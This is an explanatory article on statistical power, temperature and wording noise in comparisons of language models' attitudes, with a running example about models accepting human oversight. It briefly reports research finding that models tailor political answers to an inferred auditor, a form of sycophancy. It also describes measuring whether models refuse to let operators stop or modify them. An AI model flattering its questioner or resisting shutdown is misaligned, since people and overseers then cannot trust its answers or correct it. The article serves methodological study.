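# Statistical power and sampling noise in small-scale comparisons of language models' attitudes

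## What a comparison of model attitudes measures

Language models, the computer programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text word by word. People consult these services about politics, ethics and personal decisions, so researchers have begun to measure the attitudes expressed in the answers. Most use the method of an opinion poll, asking several models the same questions, turning the answers into numbers and comparing the averages. They then describe one model as more left-wing, more cautious or more accepting of human oversight than another.

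Many studies that compare models' attitudes ask only a few dozen questions and collect a handful of answers to each. If researchers repeated such a study, every average would change slightly, and so would the gap between any two models. Statisticians call this variation noise. Part of it is sampling noise, the variation that remains when the model, the question and the wording all stay the same. Noise lowers a study's power, which is the probability that the study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists.

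### From questions to a score

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) compared the environmental attitudes of 31 models in a fairly typical way. They took 17 questions from a long-running German survey, seven about emotional reactions to environmental problems and ten about how people think about them. They gave every model the questions in the same prompt, the text a model responds to. To limit chance variation, they set the temperature, which controls how far a model's word choices depart from the most probable ones, to zero. They then converted the chosen options into scores from 0 to 10. On both emotion and thinking, 19 of the 31 models scored above the average German respondent.

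Other researchers handle the same steps differently. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. They asked each question separately, five times, at the model's default temperature. A short program extracted the number of the chosen option from each reply, and they averaged those numbers to get the model's score.

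In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) let the models reply in their own words and used a second language model, an AI judge, to sort the replies. For questions about whether an operator may stop or modify the model, the categories were acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal. Kaplan counted only outright acceptance as the desired answer, so a conditional yes lowered a model's score as much as a refusal did. Choices like this also determine which models appear in a ranking. Kunkel and colleagues, for example, left out three models whose answers depended on the order of the options.

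### What "attitude" means for a model

In psychology, an attitude is a predisposition to respond to something with a certain degree of favour or disfavour. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) applies this definition to language models. In people, attitudes include beliefs and feelings. A questionnaire cannot establish whether a model has either, but a comparison of scores does not require this. Here, "attitude" means a stable tendency in a model's answers, with no claim about inner belief. Kaplan uses "disposition" in much the same sense. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) likewise infer a model's values from what it answers or does, and do not assume that it follows those values in other settings.

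Researchers have to test whether a given tendency is stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that models kept their relative order, from more to less willing to take risks, across drone navigation, medical triage and financial allocation, but that how sharply each model adjusted its decisions to the perceived risk varied from task to task.

Political answers look less stable. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 strongly partisan survey questions. Under the default prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers added a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. Models seem to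 assume a particular kind of asker even when the prompt doesn't identify one. When they were told to describe the likely asker, 94% of their replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. An attitude score therefore describes a tendency under a particular prompt, and two models should be compared only under the same prompt.

How much models can differ also depends on the topic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a rough measure of this by estimating the share of reliably measurable variation in behaviour that is specific to individual models. That share ranges from about 4% for which subjects models find hard, where they largely agree, to about 97% in some tests of models acting as agents. Where models are nearly alike, a study needs more data to detect the small differences between them.

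All of this concerns a model that answers for itself, but researchers also use models to imitate human respondents. One prompt in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a college-educated White man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat, and instructs the model to answer the survey question as he would. A good answer is the one that man would give, so the model's own leanings are a source of error. Such studies give indirect evidence about a model's own attitudes. Kunkel and colleagues separated the two uses by testing roles such as "You are a CFO" separately from the default prompt.

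### Is a gap of 0.30 real?

In a hypothetical study, models A and B each answer 20 questions about human oversight of AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers use one wording of each question and ask it in five separate runs, so each model gives 100 answers. A averages 3.80 and B averages 3.50, a difference of 0.30. Can the researchers report that A is more accepting of oversight?

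Kaplan had each of 40 versions and configurations of two models answer the same questions twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers was zero, but on questions about self-interest, the share of desired answers still typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Before concluding that two models differ, researchers need to know how large a gap noise alone tends to produce.

If the study were repeated many times, each time with fresh runs and 20 new questions on the same theme, the gap between the models would vary. It might be 0.41 in one repetition and 0.12 in the next. The average gap over many repetitions is the true difference. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the gap in a single study and the true difference. Suppose it is 0.20 in this example. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score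 and remarks that conventional question-and-answer evaluations mostly omit it.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −0.09 to 0.69. Roughly, it contains the true differences that fit the data reasonably well, which here range from a slight lead for B to a large one for A. Across many valid studies, 95% of the intervals produced by this method would contain the true value. Reading the 95% as the chance that this particular interval contains the true difference is one of 25 common misreadings listed by Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

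*Statistical significance* depends on the P value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the true difference were zero and every other assumption of the analysis held. For a gap of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, the P value is about 0.13. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the P value is 0.05 or less, so this gap is not significant. A and B could still differ, since a true difference of 0.60 is as far from the observed 0.30 as zero is and fits the data equally well. The P value is also not the probability that chance produced the gap, because the calculation assumes that chance alone was at work.

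Significance depends on the precision of the estimate as well as on the models. With a standard error of 0.10, the same gap of 0.30 would have a P value of 0.003.

The *effect size* is the magnitude of the difference, here 0.30 points, or 7.5% of the scale's range. Whether a difference of that size matters is a judgement about oversight, which cannot be settled by a significance test. Kunkel and colleagues also caution that because their models all scored between 6 and 10, a plot of that range may make modest differences look large.

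Some researchers divide the difference by a standard deviation, a measure of spread, so the size of the result depends on whose spread they use. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) illustrates this, though indirectly, because the models posed as members of the public. GPT-4o mini scored about 8 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale when it received all the questions together than when it received them one at a time. That shift equals 2.4 standard deviations of the human population but 8.6 standard deviations of the model's own repeated runs, which barely varied.

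With a standard error of 0.20, the observed gap has to exceed 0.39 to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.40, the study's *power*, or its chance of detecting that difference, would be only about 50%. Kaplan follows convention in defining the minimum detectable difference as the smallest true difference that a design would detect 80% of the time, or about 2.8 standard errors. In this example that is 0.56, nearly twice the gap the researchers found. Researchers should calculate the minimum detectable difference before collecting data. As Greenland and colleagues point out, power computed afterwards from the observed gap only restates the P value.

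### Real under which repetition?

The standard error of 0.20 is based on the assumption that a repetition of the comparison would use new questions. Defining repetition differently changes both the standard error and what it means to ask whether the difference is real.

The narrowest version of the question is whether the gap would recur if the researchers sent the same 20 questions, in the same words, to the same two models tomorrow. Here only sampling noise matters. If it produces a standard error of 0.07, the confidence interval now runs from 0.16 to 0.44, and A's lead on these 20 questions is secure.

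A model's answers may vary with the wording of a question, and this variation is wording noise. For example, a model may respond differently to "Humans should be able to switch off any AI system" and "No AI system should be beyond human power to switch off", though they express much the same opinion. The invented study used only one wording of each question, so nobody can estimate wording noise from its data, however many runs it contains. Kaplan's design allows for wording noise by asking each question in six paraphrases.

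Other researchers might also have written 20 different questions about oversight. Model A may score much higher than the other model on questions about shutdown but lower on questions about audits, so the average gap depends on how many of each kind the questionnaire includes. This is question noise, and it is the reason for the larger standard error of 0.20. Extra runs do little to reduce it because the 100 answers from each model cover only 20 questions, and only the questions count as independent evidence for a conclusion about oversight in general.

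The same data can thus support one claim and not the other. For tests with right and wrong answers, the February 2026 *New Report* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second. A researcher who cares only about these 20 questions can stop after rerunning them. But "A is more accepting of oversight than B" is a claim about a theme, so the gap must also appear with new wordings and new questions.

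### Precision and validity

A score can have a small standard error and still not be valid, meaning that it doesn't measure what the researchers intended. Jung and colleagues found moderately consistent answers to their tests, yet models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in practical tasks such as writing reference letters. One possible reason is that a model answers differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire moved about 0.75 points towards the socially desirable end of a five-point scale when it was given 20 questions at a time instead of one. More runs would not remove this shift, which is two and a half times the gap between A and B.

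## Sampling and temperature

Sampling noise is the easiest kind of noise to observe, because a researcher only has to ask the same question again. It arises because language models choose words partly at random, and temperature controls much of it. Some researchers, including Kunkel and colleagues, lower the temperature before comparing models. This makes the answers steadier but also changes the average answer.

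### From probabilities to answers

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If the prompt asks for a single word or number, the answer depends on one or two draws. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the answer comes after hundreds of draws, and an early difference between two runs can lead to different conclusions.

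Temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model answers "agree" with a probability of 60% and "disagree" with 40%, a temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead, and the answer is always "agree".

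If "agree" scores 1 and "disagree" scores 0, the average over many runs rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and then to 1.00 as the temperature falls to 0. Temperature 0 removes the sampling noise, but it also hides the fact that the model would disagree in 40% of runs at the original temperature.

Temperature also changes the gaps between models. If one model agrees with a statement 55% of the time and another 45% at a temperature of 1, the gap of 10 percentage points grows to 20 points at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100 points at 0. If the models instead agree 95% and 60% of the time, the gap of 35 points disappears at 0, because both models then always agree with the statement.

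Temperature also affects averages on graded scales. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* that a higher temperature tends to pull the average towards the middle of an ordered scale, while a lower one tends to pull it towards the single most likely answer. Suppose model A answers one question about oversight with 1 in 5% of runs, 2 in 10%, 3 in 20%, 4 in 30% and 5 in 35%, for an average of 3.80. The table shows how temperature changes that average and the score on the agree/disagree question.

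| Temperature | Average, agree/disagree question | Average, question on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.21 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the average on the 1–5 scale by 0.41, more than the 0.30 difference between A and B. Over a whole questionnaire, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. But if a model leans the same way on most questions, the shifts don't cancel, and a lower temperature makes the model look more extreme.

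### Why a lower temperature may not add precision

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that lower setting. The argument is based on splitting the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into sampling noise and the variance between questions, which causes question noise.

Miller's example uses true/false questions scored 1 or 0, but the arithmetic is the same for "agree" and "disagree". Suppose a model's probability of scoring 1 varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12. A single answer to a question with probability *x* has a sampling variance of *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4.

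At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, so sampling noise disappears. But half the questions now score 1 and the other half 0, which makes the variance between questions 1/4, three times its value at temperature 1. The total variance is the same as for a single run at temperature 1.

Averaging over repeated runs of each question reduces sampling noise but not the variance between questions. With five runs per question at temperature 1, the total variance falls to 1/12 + 1/30, or about 0.12. A 20-question study would then have a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.11 at temperature 0.

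In a second example, the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the model leans towards "agree", with an average score of 2/3. At temperature 0, the probability rounds up to 1 for three quarters of the questions, and the average becomes 3/4. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With a single run per question, the total variance would be slightly lower at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 (0.19 against 0.22), but the average would be 8 percentage points too high, and this error would recur in every repetition of the study.

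This matters less when the model's answers vary little. If it gives the same answer 98% of the time, rounding that to 100% changes little. The argument is also weaker for a researcher who cares only about the exact questions asked, since the variance between questions is then irrelevant and temperature 0 removes nearly all the noise. Even so, a score at temperature 0 shows which answer is most probable, not how often the model gives it. Both are legitimate to measure, but the frequency is what people encounter when they use a chat service at its ordinary settings.

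### Averaging runs and reading probabilities

Miller recommends two other ways to reduce sampling noise without changing the temperature. The more widely applicable one is to ask each question several times and average the answers, which divides the sampling variance by the number of runs. In the example with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains. Miller's rule is to stop adding runs once the remaining sampling noise is much smaller than the variance between questions.

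In the comparison of models A and B, five runs per question gave a standard error of 0.07 from sampling noise alone. One run would have given about 0.16, and 20 runs 0.035. Because the 100 answers are not independent, researchers should average the runs within each question before calculating the standard error across the question averages.

A few runs give little information about any single question. A model that agrees with a statement 60% of the time will disagree more often than it agrees in about 32% of five-run samples. Describing a model's position on one statement therefore takes many more runs than estimating its average over a questionnaire.

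The runs also have to be independent. Each should start a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them. Some systems store answers and return a copy when the same request arrives again. To rule this out, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave every repeat a new random seed, the number that starts the random draws.

The other method removes sampling noise. If the answer is a single token, such as a number from 1 to 5, a researcher can read the model's probability for each option and calculate the average directly. For the question above, the average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.80. Abels and colleagues obtained their survey answers this way.

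Reading answer probabilities directly works only if the provider reveals them and the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the probabilities for the final answer depend on that reasoning, which might differ in another run. The method also fails for free-text replies like those in Kaplan's study. Reading only the permitted options also leaves out any probability the model gives to a refusal. Where direct reading is impossible, researchers have to rely on repeated runs.

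### Repeated runs at temperature 0

Suppose the researchers ask A the same question five times at temperature 0 and receive "agree" five times. The software took the most probable option each time and would have done the same had "agree" been ahead by only 51% to 49%, so the repeated answer is not evidence of a firm opinion. The four extra runs also add no evidence about how often the model would agree at its normal setting, so the researchers should count the five answers as one. A standard error calculated from all five would be zero, which is misleading.

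In practice, the five answers may differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step, so the order of a calculation can affect its last digits. In common double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.3, gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.1, gives 0.6. Computing a model's probabilities takes an enormous number of such operations, usually at much lower precision.

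Providers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. The same request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the service is busy than when it is quiet. A different type of chip or a software update can have the same effect. These differences are tiny and usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first. The rest of a long answer may then differ too, because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far.

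Variation at temperature 0 is a poor measure of sampling noise because it occurs mainly where options are nearly tied and depends on the provider's hardware and workload. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%, its one-word answer would almost never change at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 two of its answers would differ about half the time. Researchers who have a reason to use temperature 0 can send some identical requests at different times and report how many answers changed, but that number does not provide a standard error for the model's attitude.

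### How often models repeat an answer

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about models that answer for themselves. The researchers gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, sending one question per request and asking for a single number. In the relevant condition, the prompt did not tell the models whom to imitate. The researchers used the default temperature of 1.0 and set no random seed. They kept the randomness on purpose because noise would tend to hide the shared pattern they were looking for, which made their test stricter.

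Three of the questions happened to appear twice in the same questionnaire, with identical prompts. This produced 150 possible pairs of answers, 139 of which had two usable replies. The model gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of those 139 pairs.

On a question with only two options, two runs of a model would give the same answer 70.5% of the time if the model chose one option in about 82% of runs. For the 60/40 model, two runs would match only 52% of the time. These examples are illustrative, since the same overall figure could also come from a mixture of models that always repeat their answers and models that often switch.

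The figure is only a rough guide. It rests on three questions, all from anxiety questionnaires with four answer options, and a model's answers about anxiety may vary more or less than its answers about politics or oversight. Even if the 139 pairs were fully independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. The figure also applies to bare numerical answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. Lower temperatures would normally produce more matches.

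Averaging over many questions gives a much steadier result. For the three repeated questions, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean that models kept the same relative positions. Plisiecki and colleagues also found 35 questions that appeared in two questionnaires with the same answer scale, and the models' average answers to these questions had a correlation of 0.915 between the two questionnaires. A ranking of models based on one answer to one question is very unreliable. Using several dozen questions makes the ranking fairly repeatable, at least when the models differ as widely as these 50 did, but two similar models could still easily swap places.

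Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a larger test, but with models that imitated people. They gave each model profiles of 30 Lithuanian employees and had it complete the same workplace questionnaires 20 times for each profile. Reliability, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between profiles rather than between repeats, ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, with a median of 0.87. A model asked about its own attitudes has no such profiles, so these numbers do not apply to it directly.

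The wide range, with DeepSeek 3.2 at the bottom and GPT-5.4 among those at the top, still suggests that a number of runs that is ample for one model may be too small for another. The average answer to a question differed by only 0.05 points between two repeats, but each average covered 30 profiles, so single answers must have varied more, by something like a quarter of a point.

### Conflicting experiments on temperature

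Two studies from 2026 found that changing the temperature made little difference, and two others found that temperature affected how well models reproduced human answers. In all four studies, the models imitated survey respondents, so the evidence on models' own attitudes is indirect.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had models answer questions about AI on behalf of more than 10,000 Europeans, using each person's background. They repeated the exercise with three models at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Average scores differed from those at 0.5 by at most about 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Individual respondents' scores changed more. Their correlation with the scores at 0.5 ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, and some of the change is probably sampling noise.

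Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, invented 120 residents of a fictional Italian town and used one DeepSeek model to simulate their trust in the local council. Some residents' backgrounds implied distrust, and others' implied confidence. At temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the simulation met all seven of the study's criteria, which included that answers reflect those backgrounds and remain stable when the model started afresh. The amount of noise was similar at all three settings. The study tested whether the simulation was consistent with its own design, so it does not show that the answers were accurate or that another model would behave the same way.

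Abels and colleagues compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, in ten countries. Lowering the temperature made the predicted national averages less accurate with every prompting method they tried. A temperature of 0.3, which earlier researchers had used, did worse than the default of 1. One would expect this if the less likely answers carry information about the range of human opinion.

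Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, raised the temperature instead of lowering it. They showed three models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and had them predict that person's answers to another. They then checked whether the two questionnaires were correlated as strongly in the simulation as among real people. Raising the temperature by 0.2 and then by 0.4 above each model's default increased the error every time. For Llama 3.1, for example, the average error in the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.33 and then 0.36. The test covered only six pairs of questionnaires with 40 simulated people each, and it included no temperature below the default.

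Degli Esposti measured consistency and Lee and Wang measured correlations, both of which can change independently of an average, so their results need not conflict with the others. The main conflict is between D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, whose averages hardly moved, and Abels and colleagues, whose averages became less accurate. The averages in the D'Ecclesiis study may have been stable because the models already gave one answer nearly all the probability on most questions. A probability of 95% becomes 99.7% at a temperature of 0.5, which hardly affects the average. Shifts in opposite directions may also have cancelled out over thousands of profiles and several questions. Neither study tested these explanations.

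Accuracy against human data is irrelevant to a model's own attitudes, since there is no human answer that the model ought to match. So neither the finding of Abels and colleagues nor that of Lee and Wang shows that the default temperature gives a truer picture of a model's attitude. The arithmetic behind the shift still applies, because it is the same whether or not the model plays a role.

The stability that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found is harder to transfer to a study of 20 questions with no profiles, which has far fewer opportunities for shifts to cancel. However, Lee and Wang also tested a model without any profile, which comes closer to measuring the model's own answers. On a short questionnaire about decision-making, 60% of its answers were at the midpoint and none were the second or fourth of the five options. They report that answers without a profile bunched on a few options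 at every temperature tested. On questions where the answers bunch like this, temperature may matter little. The only way to know is to run part of the questionnaire at two temperatures and see whether the gap between the models changes.

### When researchers cannot set the temperature

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė specified a temperature of 0.7 for all 37 models in their study, but the setting did not apply to several of them. Anthropic had removed the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers' own software ran OpenAI's GPT-5 family at its default. A table that lists one temperature for all models may therefore be wrong for some of them.

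D'Ecclesiis and colleagues warn that providers implement temperature on their own scales, so a value of 0.5 can produce different degrees of randomness in different models. Setting two models to the same temperature is therefore a weaker control than it looks. The gap between the models can also depend on the setting, so a comparison at 0.5 and one at the default temperatures may give different results even if neither is wrong.

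For most comparisons of attitudes, it is most practical to leave each model at its default settings, ask every question several times and report the settings used. This approach describes the models as their providers supply them, and it works for models whose temperature can't be adjusted.

Researchers should also record how much reasoning the model did before answering, where that is adjustable. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched six models from minimal to high reasoning, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, shifted by clearly more than run-to-run noise. Neither of those two ran at the requested temperature.

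## Paraphrasing the question

Repeated runs all use the same wording of the question and the instruction around it, so they can't measure wording noise, which requires testing several wordings.

### Why more runs do not help

Suppose the researchers comparing models A and B had used three wordings of their 20 questions, with so many runs of each that almost no sampling noise remained. They might have found these averages:

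| Wording | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.80 | 3.50 | 0.30 |
| Second | 3.60 | 3.30 | 0.30 |
| Third | 3.65 | 3.60 | 0.05 |

The second wording lowers both scores by 0.20. This shift affects a description of either model alone, but it cancels when researchers subtract one model's score from the other's, provided both models received the same wording. Only shifts that differ by model add noise to a comparison. The third wording lowers A's score by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.10, which shrinks the gap to 0.05. Researchers who used only the third wording would have measured this smaller gap, and extra runs would only have made them more certain of it.

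Suppose such model-specific shifts typically move the gap by 0.15. With one wording and five runs per question, sampling noise contributes another 0.07, so the standard error for these 20 questions is √(0.15² + 0.07²), or about 0.17. Twenty runs per question would reduce it only to 0.15. If the researchers instead used five wordings with one run each, they would still collect 100 answers per model, but the wording noise would fall to 0.15/√5, or 0.07, and the standard error to 0.10.

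The effect of a paraphrase also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Rewording the instruction, for example from "What is your view?" to "State your opinion", affects all 20 questions at once, so adding questions does not average out the effect. Rewording one statement affects only that question, and such effects partly cancel across a questionnaire unless many of them shift answers in the same direction.

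### Older and newer models on the Political Compass

The best-known demonstration of wording noise uses the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) kept the statements the same and wrote ten versions of the question that introduces them, for example replacing "What is your opinion on the following proposition" with "What is your view". They tested two models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.

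Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing across versions of the question on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map in all ten versions, though their exact positions changed.

Their results also show that the same change of wording can shift two models differently. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, Mistral scored −6.0 on the economic axis, 2.4 units to the left of its score when asked for its "perspective". GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 under "perceives", 1.7 units to the right of its score when told to state its opinion. These were the largest gaps between any two wordings for each model. If the wordings had shifted both models equally, Mistral's scores for "perspective" and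 "state your opinion" would have been about 4 units apart, but no two of its scores differed by more than 2.4. At least part of the shift would therefore not have cancelled out in a comparison of the two models.

Newer models contradict themselves less, but rewording still changes their scores. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reworded the statements themselves by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English statements. They gave each model both versions four times. The average answers to the original and reworded versions had a correlation of 0.81 for GPT-3.5, and between 0.91 and 0.95 for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large.

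Even so, the economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right, by between 0.9 and 2.5 units. A high correlation does not rule this out, because it shows only that a model still agrees most with the same statements, not that its average score has stayed the same. About 0.9 units of the shift was common to all four models and would cancel in a comparison between them, but the remaining differences, of up to 1.6 units, would not. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause.

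*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary et al., 2026) compared opinion questions with factual ones on four families of openly available models, again at a temperature of 0. For each question, it measured the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer. Paraphrasing the instruction gave an average share of 89% for opinions and 94% for facts. Only replacing words with near-synonyms gave 93% and 94%. Opinion questions are thus somewhat more sensitive to paraphrasing, but most answers stay the same.

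### Wording noise against the gaps between models

Whether this much movement matters depends on how far apart the models are. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared this movement directly with the differences between models. They gave 12 models ten questions on subjects such as trust, religion, national pride and abortion, taken from the Integrated Values Survey, an international survey of human values.

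Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question under 30 different system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Each prompt was an instruction to answer as a human being, and combined one of three tones (neutral, friendly or combative) with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person", "a typical individual" or "a world citizen". To measure sampling noise separately, they also asked each question ten times under a single neutral prompt, with a new random seed each time where the provider allowed it.

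The noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question is the standard deviation between runs plus the standard deviation between prompts, divided by the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a model's answer exceeds the typical spread between models.

Three of the 120 pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117, 49 had a ratio above 1, and 14 had a ratio above 2. The median ratio was 0.87. The highest was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, on the question of whether abortion is justifiable.

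Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by their answers to the same ten questions. Here too, the models' approximate positions were more stable than their exact ones. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Under the neutral tone, every model that answered enough questions to be placed was in the self-expression half of the map.

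The count of 49 depends on how the ratio is calculated. Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge, because independent sources of noise partly offset each other. Taking the square root of the summed squares leaves about 37 pairs with a ratio above 1. Wording noise alone exceeds the spread between models in about 14 pairs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ran at their default temperature throughout, so their variation between prompts already contains some sampling noise, which the ratio therefore includes twice.

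The ratio also counts every effect of wording as noise, including shifts that the models share. The friendly and combative tones both moved the models, on average, towards the same corner of the map. That shared movement would cancel out in a comparison of two models.

More importantly, the ratio describes a single answer, whereas most studies average many. Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers on abortion, given on a scale from 1 to 10, had a standard deviation of 0.88 between runs and 2.05 between prompts, against a spread of 1.46 between models. The square-root formula gives a ratio of 1.53 for a single answer. Averaging ten runs under one prompt lowers it only to 1.42, but averaging one run under each of ten prompts lowers it to 0.48. A question with a ratio above 1 can therefore still be useful if it is asked in several wordings.

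The results also depend on the choice of models. Nine of the 12 are small open models, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, and they account for 40 of the 49 high ratios. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had high ratios in nine of their 30 pairs. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on only two, so a stronger model is not always steadier. The result for Claude is a minimum, because the study recorded no sampling noise for it.

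Finally, this evidence is indirect, because a model told to be an average human being is not giving its own views. An average person and a world citizen may hold different views, so a model that answers differently for each may be following its instructions. The study gives good reason not to rank models on one question in one wording, but it does not show that 42% of all comparisons between models are meaningless.

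### Evidence that answers are stable

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on over 300 topics, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers. Across paraphrases, the larger models (34 billion parameters or more) were about as consistent as, or more consistent than, the 81 people who answered several phrasings of the same questions. Like those people, chat models were more consistent on some topics than on others, and they were less consistent on controversial topics.

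Later work on different material supports this. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote for or against thousands of real motions from the Dutch and Norwegian parliaments. Paraphrasing the instruction sometimes changed smaller models' votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini remained highly stable. The models' overall political positions were consistent across all versions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) adds indirect evidence from models that predicted people's survey answers. Four system prompts that all asked for a consistent respondent led to only small differences.

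Röttger and colleagues found GPT-3.5 unstable, while Chen and colleagues found it stable, so the model alone cannot explain their disagreement. It comes partly from what they counted. Röttger and colleagues counted a statement as contradictory if even one of ten versions reversed the answer. If a model gave its usual answer 95% of the time, independently in each version, about 40% of statements (25 of 62) would still show at least one reversal. GPT-3.5 had 23. The actual reversals were concentrated on certain statements, but the calculation shows how a model can be consistent on average and still contradict itself on many statements.

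How researchers read the answers also matters. At a temperature of 0, a model that favours "agree" by 51% to 49% under one wording and "disagree" by the same margin under another appears to reverse its opinion completely. Moore and colleagues worked with the probabilities, so the same change would have had little effect on their results. Their findings and those of Röttger and colleagues could therefore both be right about the same model.

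The studies also reworded different parts of the prompt. Moore and colleagues paraphrased the question, whereas Röttger and colleagues changed the text around it. To make the models choose an option, Röttger and colleagues also added a line saying that the asker would otherwise lose their job. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied these parts separately in 13 small open models playing assigned characters. In most of the models, rewording the task instruction changed the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. This indirect evidence suggests that researchers who paraphrase only their questions may miss a large part of the wording noise.

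Model size also matters. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tested whether models kept their opinions when questions were reworded, before comparing those opinions. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters failed, while a Phi model with 3 billion passed. For a comparison of two large models, the results of Moore and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues are probably a better guide. But matching human consistency is a modest standard when the gap between the models is only 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Rewording can change how models rank even when their answers are stable enough to give them the same broad label.

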